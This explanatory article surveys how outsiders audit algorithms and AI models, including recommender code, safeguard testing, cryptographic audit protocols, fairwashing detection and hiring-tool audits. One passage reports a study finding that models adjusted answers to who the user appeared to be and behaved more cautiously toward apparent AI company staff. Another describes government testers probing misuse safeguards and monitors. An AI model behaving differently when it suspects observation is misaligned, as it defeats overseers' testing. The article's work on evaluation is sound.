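Most of the important decisions fell outside the first class. Navi predicts the probability of each of 15 reactions to a post, such as a like or a reply. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get the post's score. The code sets every weight to zero by default, which would give every post the same score, so X must use other values.

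Those values can reverse the ranking. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07. Documents from X's 2023 release suggested that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, which would give A 0.37 and B 0.85. An auditor who has all the published code but not the current weights can't tell whether X would rank A or B first.

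The treatment of paying users is similarly unclear. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those boosts, but the ranking model still receives the author's verification status. An auditor would have to run the model on the same posts with and without the checkmark to learn whether paying still gets authors more attention.

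X's language model, Grok, can also label posts as spam, low quality or politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the political label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. But the software can log how many posts of each kind a particular viewer received. This logging is off by default, and outsiders can't tell from the release whether X has turned it on or what else might use the records.

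Their method includes a check that the current system uses each piece of code. Without this check, they would have reported 36 missing settings that belong to code left over from 2023. An engineer at X could probably have explained this in minutes, which supports Chiodo's point about staff.

Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the published code. Elon Musk, X's owner, said in 2023 that the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public copy has had only two substantial updates since its first release. In January 2026, X separately published a rewritten version, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine.

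The code is still useful for deciding what to request. Morosini and colleagues found that X's For You feed amplified right-leaning posts, but they couldn't tell why from their test accounts. The cause might be the posts X considers, the weights or the boost for certain authors. A researcher could now ask for the weights in use on particular dates, which is much easier to justify under Article 40(4) than a request for "the algorithm". For Grok's labels, the researcher should ask for the stored results as well as the prompts, because the model might label the same post differently if run again.

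### Testing AI models before and after release

AI developers have given some outsiders deeper access than platforms have, mostly by agreement. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test leading models before release. In September 2025 OpenAI described how AISI examined the company's safeguards against biological misuse. AISI received versions of models that would not refuse requests, and it could see the reasoning of the system that monitored conversations. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

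That access let the testers study the safeguards separately. If an attack failed, they could tell whether the model or the monitor had stopped it, while someone with an ordinary account could only guess. But a developer that grants access voluntarily can limit the time, tools or versions available. A report on such a test should state those limits, because finding no serious weakness in three days with a chat window is much weaker evidence than finding none in two months with the model's parameters.

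Independent testers usually have only an ordinary user account, which the developer may suspend if they try to defeat the model's safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed that developers make two promises to people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Without the second, testers protected from lawsuits could still lose access to the model before finishing the audit.

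Someone has to decide who is acting in good faith, since a criminal looking for bomb-making instructions may send the same prompts as a researcher. If the developer decides, it can favour researchers it likes. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet testers instead. The Commission's ruling on scraping may offer testers some protection in Europe now that the DSA covers ChatGPT, but it concerns the collection of public data, which probably does not include attempts to make a chatbot misbehave.

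### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies slow the improvement of their models' capabilities and have outside evaluators work inside the companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish what they found.

The plan would give evaluators the staff access that Chiodo considers essential, but Chiodo still called it "extremely naive". People who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff may befriend them and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

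The other main objection is that Anthropic would keep the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information from what is published. Chiodo thinks this defeats the purpose. Amodei answers that the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards replies that decisions about what to remove will be political and commercial regardless of the rule.

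Some removals are necessary, since a report could otherwise explain how to bypass a safeguard that the company hasn't fixed. But an embarrassing finding will often contain proprietary details too, and readers can't judge why a passage was deleted if they can't see it. Amodei's promise would be more convincing if someone independent of Anthropic could read the full report and rule on each disputed passage. The evaluators could also publish the number of deletions and the reason given for each.

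Working inside a company might not solve the problem of models that behave differently under test. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models adapted their answers to who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer apparent AI company employees more cautiously. An embedded evaluator might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Chiodo recommends sampling the model's behaviour when it has no sign of being observed. Embedded evaluators could do this with records of real use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

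### Sending the analysis to the data

Remote analysis tries to avoid the choice between handing over sensitive data and refusing access to it. The auditor writes a program, the program runs on the company's computers, and only approved results leave. Casper and colleagues describe a version that starts with a mock-up:

1. The company gives the auditor an imitation of the model and data, with the same structure but no real secrets.
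2. The auditor writes a test and corrects its errors on the imitation.
3. The auditor submits the finished test, which runs on the real model and data.
4. The auditor receives the results after a check that they reveal nothing confidential.

For the lender in earlier sections, the auditor's program could read 100,000 loan applications and return only the number of applicants and approvals in each group. The auditor would learn the approval gap without seeing anyone's income.

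Even totals and averages can reveal private information, so somebody has to check them. Suppose an auditor asks for the average income of 500 refused applicants and gets £31,000, then leaves out one person and gets £30,940 for the other 499. Multiplying each average by the number of people and subtracting shows that the person left out earns £60,940. To prevent this, the host can refuse requests that overlap too closely, or add a little random noise to each answer. But noise that barely changes an average for 50,000 people may make an average for 50 useless. Small minorities are therefore the hardest groups to study this way, though auditors often need to study them most.

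The mock-up can also mislead the auditor. If the real records contain duplicates or missing values that the mock-up lacks, the program may run without an error and return a wrong figure. The auditor should be able to ask about such problems and request simple checks, such as the number of blank entries in each column.

Meta tried a similar arrangement during the 2020 US election, with its own employees handling the raw data. Outside academics helped design the experiments and had the final say over what the papers reported. One experiment, with more than 20,000 Facebook users, gave some a chronological feed for three months and left the rest with the usual algorithmic one. The chronological group spent less time on Facebook and saw more political and untrustworthy content than the rest, but their political attitudes did not measurably differ.

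Outsiders could not have run that experiment with test accounts, which have no attitudes to change. But the academics depended on Meta for the data and for knowledge of how its systems worked. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, described the result as "independence by permission". Bagchi and colleagues later found that Facebook had temporarily changed its ordinary algorithm during the study period to reduce untrustworthy news. As a result, the usual feed may have looked better against the chronological one than it would have a few months earlier.

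## How can an auditor tell that the answers are real?

In 2024, regulators in Japan were worried about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some with fake celebrity endorsements made by AI. To see whether Meta was dealing with them, the regulators searched its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. According to internal Meta documents reported by Horwitz and Tham (2025) for Reuters, the company's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most to find scams in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and in the last four days they found none.

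Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. A Japanese lawmaker praised the fall in fraudulent ads. Japan did not impose the rule, though it isn't clear how much the cleaner search results contributed to that. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for".

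A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so there were fewer scams for users to see. That is a fair point about the deleted ads, but the regulators were treating their searches as a sample of all the ads. Once Meta had removed the scams those searches would find, the regulators could learn little from the results about the scams that remained.

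Strictly, audit manipulation means giving auditors different answers from those ordinary users get. Meta's deletions were similar but milder, because they applied to everyone. Manipulation is easiest when a company answers auditors through a separate interface or receives the whole list of test cases before it has to reply. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, but in audit manipulation the company decides to change the answers.

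### How few answers a company has to change

Suppose the lender from earlier sections receives 400 test applications, 200 from each group. Its software would approve 120 from group A (60%) and 100 from group B (50%), a gap of ten percentage points when the rule allows five. Ten extra approvals in group B would raise that group's rate to 55%, and the lender would pass.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove the general rule:

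changes needed ≥ (true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group

If the lender were one point over the limit, it would need to change only two of the 400 answers. Cheating is also easier when the groups are uneven. If group B had only 40 of the 400 applications, each changed answer would move its rate by 2.5 points, so two changes would hide the full five-point excess.

### Canary queries

An auditor can catch some of these changes with canary queries, which are audit inputs whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the company's reply to a canary differs from the known answer, the company may have altered it. Suppose the audit has n queries, of which the company changes m, and the auditor has k canaries. Let q be the probability that the company can't tell a canary from the other queries. The chance of catching at least one change is then:

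P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

If the company changes two of 400 answers, 20 canaries that it can't recognise have a 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of catching at least one change. If the company can recognise half the canaries, the chance falls to 4.9%. For the lender's ten changes, the chance is about 40% if it can't recognise any of the 20 canaries.

The formula is an approximation for small numbers of canaries. By an exact count, the auditor would need to know 311 of the 400 answers in advance to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of two changes, and knowing that many would make the audit largely unnecessary.

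Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the known answers by asking people to label the cases or by querying the company's public service. Human labels give the right answer, which may differ from the model's output, so an ordinary error by the model could look like manipulation by the company. Answers from the public service avoid that problem, provided the service gives the same answer each time and hasn't changed since the auditor queried it.

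### Hiding the questions that count

Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer many more questions than the auditor will use, without letting it know which ones matter. The procedure has five steps:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large pool of cases that resembles the people the system serves.
2. The company runs its model on every case and stores the answers in a table.
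3. It sends the auditor a short code computed from the table. This is a commitment, which works like the stored hashes in a hash-chained log. If the company later changes the table, its replies will no longer match the code.
4. The auditor picks a random subset of the pool, adds the canaries and retrieves only those answers, using a technique that hides the choice from the company.
5. The auditor measures the gap in the retrieved answers and checks the canaries.

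The technique in step 4 is private information retrieval. Suppose the table holds four answers and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, encrypts each number separately and sends the result. The encryption lets the company do arithmetic on the numbers without seeing them. The company multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the products. Three of the products are encrypted zeros, so the total is an encrypted copy of the third answer, which only the auditor can decrypt. The company does the same work on every row and can't tell which one the auditor wanted.

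#### What the hiding achieves

In an open audit, the lender knows which 400 answers count and can be certain of passing by changing ten. If the auditor instead draws the 400 at random from a pool of 2,000, split evenly between the groups, the lender has to change 50 answers to bring the pool's gap down to five points. Even then it passes only about half the time, because the 400 drawn may show a larger gap than the pool does. To pass more reliably, it has to change more than 50.

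Godinot and colleagues calculate how many changes are enough for a company to pass with probability 1 − δ:

changes = (true gap − allowed gap + γ) × size of the smaller group in the pool

Here γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ size of the smaller group in the audit set), which allows for sampling error. For a 95% chance of passing, the lender's γ is about 0.21, so it would have to push its gap 21 points below the five-point limit, which is impossible. It can at most erase the gap, which takes 100 changes and would let it pass about three times in four. A truly fair lender would also fail about one time in four, so a failure on a sample this small isn't proof that a lender is unfair.

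The paper presents the formula as the number of changes a company must make, but the theorem shows only that this many are enough. A company willing to take a bigger risk could make fewer.

A larger pool also helps the auditor less than it seems to. The chance that canaries catch false answers depends on the share of answers that are false, and 50 changes in 2,000 is the same share as ten in 400. The auditor gains only to the extent that the company overcorrects. If the lender makes 100 changes, the share of false answers doubles to 5%, and the chance that 20 unrecognised canaries catch the falsification rises from 40% to 64%.

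This explains the experiments' main result. Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets and calculated what a company would have to do to hide half its gap. They assumed each canary had an 80% chance of going unrecognised. The table shows four of the seven comparisons, each with 20 canaries.

| Decisions about | True gap in points | Answers changed, open audit | Answers changed, hidden audit set | Detection, open | Detection, hidden |
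|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 16.4 | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 37% | 60% |
| Criminal defendants, by gender | 14.8 | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 21% | 37% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 2.8 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 9% | 17% |
| Social media posts, by language | 0.8 | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

In all seven comparisons, the company could not reach the target for a reliable pass, so the calculation assumed that it would erase its whole gap. In the open audit, it erased only half. The assumption therefore doubled the share of false answers, and the chance of detection roughly doubled too. A real company might not overcorrect so much.

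Small gaps remain hard to protect. For the social media posts, an auditor using even 50 canaries would catch the company less than 3% of the time, partly because the smaller language group made up only 8% of the pool. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling the groups more evenly.

#### What it costs

The cryptography takes little time. Retrieving an answer from a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond, so the lender's auditor could fetch all 400 in under half a second. With an eight-gigabyte table, each retrieval took 3.6 seconds and transferred 2.4 megabytes. These times exclude the initial setup and the computation needed to run the model on the whole pool, which is trivial for a lending model but could be substantial for a large language model.

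The company has to cooperate, and it knows which 2,000 cases are in the pool. It could treat those cases well and everyone else differently, much as Meta concentrated on the searches it expected. Running the model itself on encrypted questions removes the need for a pool, but it takes far more computation, because the company has to do encrypted arithmetic for every layer of the model instead of one multiplication with a table.

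### Comparing the answers with other evidence

An auditor who can't impose such a protocol has other options, which demand different amounts from the company.

| Method | What it can show | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Private prior knowledge | The answers are too far from the truth to come from an honest system | Answer the queries |
| A second data source | The audit interface and the public service disagree | Leave the public service open to ordinary users |
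| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produced an answer or a score | Commit to the model and compute the proof |
| Secure hardware | A particular program ran | Run all or part of the system on special chips |

#### What the auditor already knows

Many auditors can collect their own examples of correct decisions. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied how an auditor could use them to expose manipulation. The auditor sends the company the inputs from these examples and counts how often the company's answers differ from the correct decisions. If they differ more often than the unmanipulated answers of a competent model should, the auditor suspects manipulation.

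The labels have to stay secret, because a company that knows them can choose replies that satisfy the fairness rule and stay close enough to the labels to avoid suspicion. A public dataset is therefore a poor basis for this check.

Secrecy isn't always enough, because even an honest lender's model makes mistakes. Suppose the lender's unaltered answers would disagree with the auditor's labels in 60 of 400 cases, and the auditor allows up to 80 disagreements to avoid accusing honest lenders. The lender's ten changes could raise the count to 70 at most, which is within the limit. The check also fails if the auditor's own labels show no gap between the groups, because changes that make the lender's answers look fairer then tend to move them closer to the labels.

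In experiments with photographs of celebrities and US census records, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When the researchers increased the number of labelled examples from 100 to 5,000, the gap a company could hide fell towards zero in an easy task, recognising whether someone was smiling. In three other tests, some of the gap stayed hidden however many examples the auditor had. The models were small, and the largest was a simple image-recognition network. Labels would still be the main cost of auditing a larger model, but it is hard to say what counts as a correct answer for a feed or a chatbot.

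#### A second source

A company that builds a special interface for auditors could connect it to a fairer model than the one its customers use. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only that interface can't detect the switch if the replies satisfy the rule being audited. They propose checking some of the replies against what ordinary users see.

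The two sources rarely match perfectly. An audit interface for a hiring tool might have a field for gender, while the public application form asks only for a CV. The auditor could guess gender from first names, and in the study a simple rule based on the last letter was right for 94.2% of French names. Even an honest company would therefore show about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons because of wrong guesses. An auditor willing to accept a 5% risk of a false accusation should wait for at least 13 mismatches before accusing the company.

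The researchers tested this on a simple model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Women got the favourable prediction 24% as often as men, and the simulated company altered just enough replies to appear to meet the four-fifths rule. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks, it caught the company 70% of the time. More cross-checks raised the detection rate but left fewer queries for measuring the gap between women and men.

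The auditor must not rely on the company's estimate of how often accidental mismatches occur. If the company claimed that guessing from names was wrong 30% of the time, the auditor would expect 38 mismatches and dismiss evidence of manipulation as noise.

The method is practical for regulators because the company has to do very little. However, it works only if the company can't recognise the auditor on the public service. A mismatch also doesn't prove intent, since research interfaces are often faulty. Comparing the Ad Library with Facebook would not have exposed Meta's tactic, because Meta deleted the ads from both. Ads collected from real users would have been a better check, because Meta could not have predicted which ads those users would see.

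### Proofs about the model itself

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing secret inputs such as the model's parameters. The company first publishes a commitment to the parameters. It then writes the calculation as a long list of equations and computes a short proof that its secret values satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds. This would address one of the main objections to outside access, that auditors could leak the model.

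*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys what existing systems can prove and how long it takes. The figures come from different machines and settings, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What the proof shows | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A committed model produced this answer | 31 billion parameters | One second for every 53 tokens |
| A fine-tuning step used the committed data and parameters | 13 billion | About four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step |
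| A committed model gets this score on inputs the auditor chose | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, for the operations measured |

Proofs about individual answers have become much faster to produce. A 2024 system took 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.4 seconds per token. The company Attestable now reports about 0.02 seconds per token for a model more than twice that size. A customer could use such proofs to check that a provider had not substituted a smaller model for the one it advertised.

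Proving a whole training run is much harder because each step adds to the computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed 882 seconds to prove one step for an image model with ten million parameters. At that rate, a thousand steps would take about ten days, and large language models are more than a thousand times bigger.

Liang and colleagues therefore leave the training out and prove only how the finished model performs. The auditor decides what to measure, such as the model's error on a set of documents or the difference in error between two groups, and what range of scores is acceptable. The company commits to the model's parameters before the auditor chooses the test inputs, so it can't tune the model to the test. The company then runs the model on those inputs and proves the score.

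Committing to a 13-billion-parameter model would take about half an hour, but the company needs to do it only once per model. Liang and colleagues got the 131 seconds by timing the main operations separately on invented inputs and adding up the results, rather than by timing a complete audit. At that rate, 400 inputs of 512 tokens each would occupy one graphics processor for about 15 hours, which is slow but practical for a yearly audit.

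A proof can be valid even when customers don't get the model they paid for. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a model's advertised architecture and number of parameters, but chooses parameters that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model. A proof about an audit also doesn't cover the model that customers use, unless the company attaches proofs to the answers they receive. If another program filters or overrides the model's answers, the proof has to include that program.

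### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the program. An auditor who trusts the chip can then check that the company ran the agreed model, without seeing the model's parameters. This is much faster than producing a zero-knowledge proof, because the program runs normally and doesn't have to be turned into equations.

To reduce the cost further, a company can do most of the work on ordinary hardware and use secure chips for spot checks. Xia and colleagues cite a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning, then reruns randomly chosen parts of the calculation on secure hardware. It added 11–36% to the cost of training across the models tested. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it had to store 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so fine-tuning on 100,000 examples would produce about 9 to 15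 terabytes of records.

The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software that runs the protected area. A flaw in either could let a company fake the signed statement. As with a zero-knowledge proof, the statement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is fair or that customers are using it.

These defences also assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that colludes with an auditor. Its method has several auditors report over many rounds and compares each new report with the same auditor's earlier ones, so that honest auditors aren't suspected just because their results are unusual.

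### After the audit

Suppose every answer in an audit was real. The company can still replace the model the next day with one that gives the same answers on the audited cases and different answers elsewhere. Verma and colleagues calculate how much unfairness this could add in the worst case. Let N be the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the company reversed them, and B the number of cases the auditor can check. However well the auditor chooses those cases, the company can increase the gap by at least:

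(N − B) ÷ size of the larger group

A lender with 1,000 people in each group might pass an audit with approval rates of 60% for group A and 55% for group B. It could widen the gap by approving the 400 people it had refused in group A and refusing the 550 it had approved in group B, so N is 950. If an auditor with 400 checks somehow picked only from those 950, the lender could still change the other 550 decisions and add 55 points to the gap. A random 400 would include only about 190 of the 950, so the lender could change about 760 decisions and add about 76 points.

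These figures show what an audit can't rule out, not what is likely, since no lender has an obvious reason to discriminate as much as it can. The calculation also assumes the new model can make any combination of decisions. When Verma and colleagues tried the attack with real types of model, the increases were smaller than in the worst case. Auditors did better by checking cases near the line between approval and refusal, where a slight change in the model could reverse the decision. Larger audits reduced the possible increase but didn't eliminate it.

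A drastic switch is easy to catch if the auditor can keep checking after the audit. With the hidden-set method, the company has already committed to answers for the whole pool, so the auditor could privately retrieve a few more and submit the same cases through the public service. If the company had reversed 550 of the 1,600 unaudited decisions, ten such checks would have a better than 98% chance of finding a reversed decision. If it had changed only 2.5% of them, the auditor would need almost 120 checks for a 95% chance.

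Those checks require the auditor to pass as an ordinary customer, which is harder with a lender that verifies identities than with a chatbot. A legitimate update would also change some answers, so an auditor could treat a mismatch as evidence of deception only if the company had announced each new version and committed to that version's answers.

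## Who must act on an audit, and who checks the auditors?

Even with enough genuine answers to show clearly that a lender approves too few people in one group, an auditor usually has no power to change the lender's software. Only the lender can do that, and it may not unless a regulator, a court or bad publicity gives it a reason.

### Naming companies in public

Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of facial analysis software, is a well-documented case of companies correcting a fault after an audit. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each person by gender and by lighter or darker skin, then ran the photographs through commercial gender classification software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii.

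In August 2018, about six months after the first audit's results came out, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs again for a follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each company's software got the gender wrong.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, follow-up | Lighter-skinned men, follow-up |
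|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions of their software, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. IBM's mistakes on the 271 darker-skinned women in the test set fell from about 94 to 46. Amazon's error rate for this group was close to IBM's and Megvii's in the first audit.

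This doesn't prove that naming a company works. The first audit didn't test Amazon's or Kairos's software, so those products may have been improving too. The named companies may also have tuned their software to photographs like these. But Amazon could have read the first audit, and its software still had the same fault six months later. The fault was unusually easy to correct, though, since a company could retrain its software on more varied faces without changing what it sold or to whom.

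### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited every year, publish information about the audit and notify candidates. For each race and gender group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. A tool with a ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule, which tests whether the ratio is at least 0.80. The employer has to publish the figure, but Local Law 144 doesn't stop it from using the tool.

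Few employers published anything at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 audits in the first six months. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of 267 employers that found 14 audits and 12 notices to candidates. By November 2024, at least 116 audits were public.

When an employer publishes no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it doesn't use such a tool, is breaking the law, or has decided that the law doesn't apply to it. The law covers only tools that play a predominant role in the decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out, in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, that employers can stay outside the law by giving human managers the predominant role. *Null Compliance* (2024) advises other lawmakers to consider carefully how much discretion to give the companies they regulate, and the limits of relying on job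 seekers to hold employers to account.

The published audits probably look better than the unpublished ones. Most of the audits in the Consumer Reports sample met the four-fifths rule, but other research cited there suggested that many hiring tools don't. The researchers suspected that employers were withholding bad results. A company's lawyers may advise that breaking Local Law 144 is less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which would give the employers with the worst tools the strongest reason not to publish.

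#### An audit of the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city enforced the law. According to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Job applicants were often unaware that a tool had screened them, so they were in a poor position to complain.

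The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) from the compliance website RiskTemplate. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews. The department has committed to carrying out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in a consulting firm's blog post, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

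#### What a compliant audit can miss

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but not necessarily more informative ones. Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. If recruiters routinely overrule the tool in favour of one group, an audit of the tool alone won't detect it.

The rules also require historical data, which in some circumstances may come from other employers that use the same tool. The ratio across 20 employers could be 0.90 even if the ratio at one of them were 0.60.

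Many tools score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, which sells AI auditing, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, meaning the two rates are equal. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 17 of them are men, women get interviews at less than a fifth of the rate for men.

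### A standard that weak audits can meet

The New York rules define their calculation precisely, even if it is the wrong one. A standard can also fail by leaving its tests vague. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard for software that helps crime laboratories interpret mixed DNA samples. The software compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's and calculates how strongly the evidence supports the theory that the suspect contributed to the sample. The makers of STRmix, the leading program, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

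Each laboratory has to test the program before using it in real cases, and Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. The standard, ASB 018, dates from 2020, and its developers wanted each audit to establish the kinds of sample for which the program works well enough to trust. In at least two federal cases, judges excluded results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another case, a judge counted compliance with standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

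Jin and colleagues compared the five audit reports in a public repository, all for STRmix, with the standard line by line. Wherever the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive reading. On that reading, all five audits complied, but none set the limits that the standard was meant to produce.

The most worrying omission was the laboratory analysts' estimate of how many people's DNA is in a sample. Analysts have to make this estimate before running the program, and a wrong one can change the result. In one audit, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. Two of the other audits gave the program the true number, which nobody knows in a real case, and so left out one of the steps most likely to go wrong.

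One laboratory found that the program had wrongly excluded some people whose DNA was in the sample. It reported that a trained analyst would notice the odd intermediate results and run the program again, but it didn't test whether analysts would do so. Mixtures of DNA from relatives are more likely to implicate an innocent person, yet only two of the five audits set out to test them. A memo in one report indicates that the program's developer had supplied the summary and data.

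ASB 018 allows this because it doesn't define what laboratories must do to "address" or "consider" many of the things it covers. A laboratory can "address" analysts' mistakes by writing a paragraph about them. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum testing and the steps in between. A stricter clause might require the laboratory's own analysts to estimate the number of contributors in 100 samples, and forbid using the program on any type of sample where the error rate exceeds a stated figure.

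The study has limits. More than 90 American laboratories use STRmix, so the five reports may not be typical. Three of the five predate the standard, and only one includes a claim of compliance. An official assessor might also read the standard's wording more strictly. Two of the study's authors often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software. Even so, a weak audit could leave a defendant worse off than no audit, because a judge who sees a certificate of compliance may not examine the software further.

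### Frontier AI in late 2026

The United States is now setting up audits of the most capable AI models, in some cases before anyone has agreed what the auditors should check. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to put internal controls on their models, have an internal team check the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee both. They also agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (accord quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

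The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

In December the White House published deadlines for AI labs (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is odd, because a company may agree the scope of the audit before it has written the standards that the auditor will use. Each company will also write its own standards, much as platforms set many of their own thresholds under the DSA.

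Three states passed laws on third-party audits in 2026. The summary below is based on *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped shape some of the bills.

| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication |
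| California | SB 813 and AB 1405 | Has a state agency convene groups to write standards for auditors, creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Tells a state commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation |

Only the Illinois law requires a developer to undergo an audit. California's laws regulate the auditors, and Virginia's may lead to a licensing bill in early 2027.

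Congress has proposals but has not passed a law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on audits by "independent verification organizations" and another that would protect whistleblowers at AI companies. In July the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte drafted a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would create federal oversight of how companies develop and release frontier AI. A bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

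Another proposal would make evaluation by CAISI, the federal testing centre, compulsory before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

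### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Supporters of private auditors usually point to accounting. Companies already pay for financial audits, and investors mostly trust the results because an accounting firm that approves false accounts can go out of business. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after signing off on the accounts of the energy company Enron. Private firms could also expand faster than a government agency, and the audited companies would pay for the work.

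But Arthur Andersen collapsed only after Enron's investors had lost their money. Enron's bankruptcy also exposed the bad audit, whereas a bad audit of a hiring tool may never be discovered, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. Auditors have less reason to worry about their reputation if their mistakes are unlikely to be discovered. An auditor that depends on the company for next year's contract also has a reason to be lenient. X hired a different firm after FTI's critical DSA audit, though that alone doesn't show why it switched.

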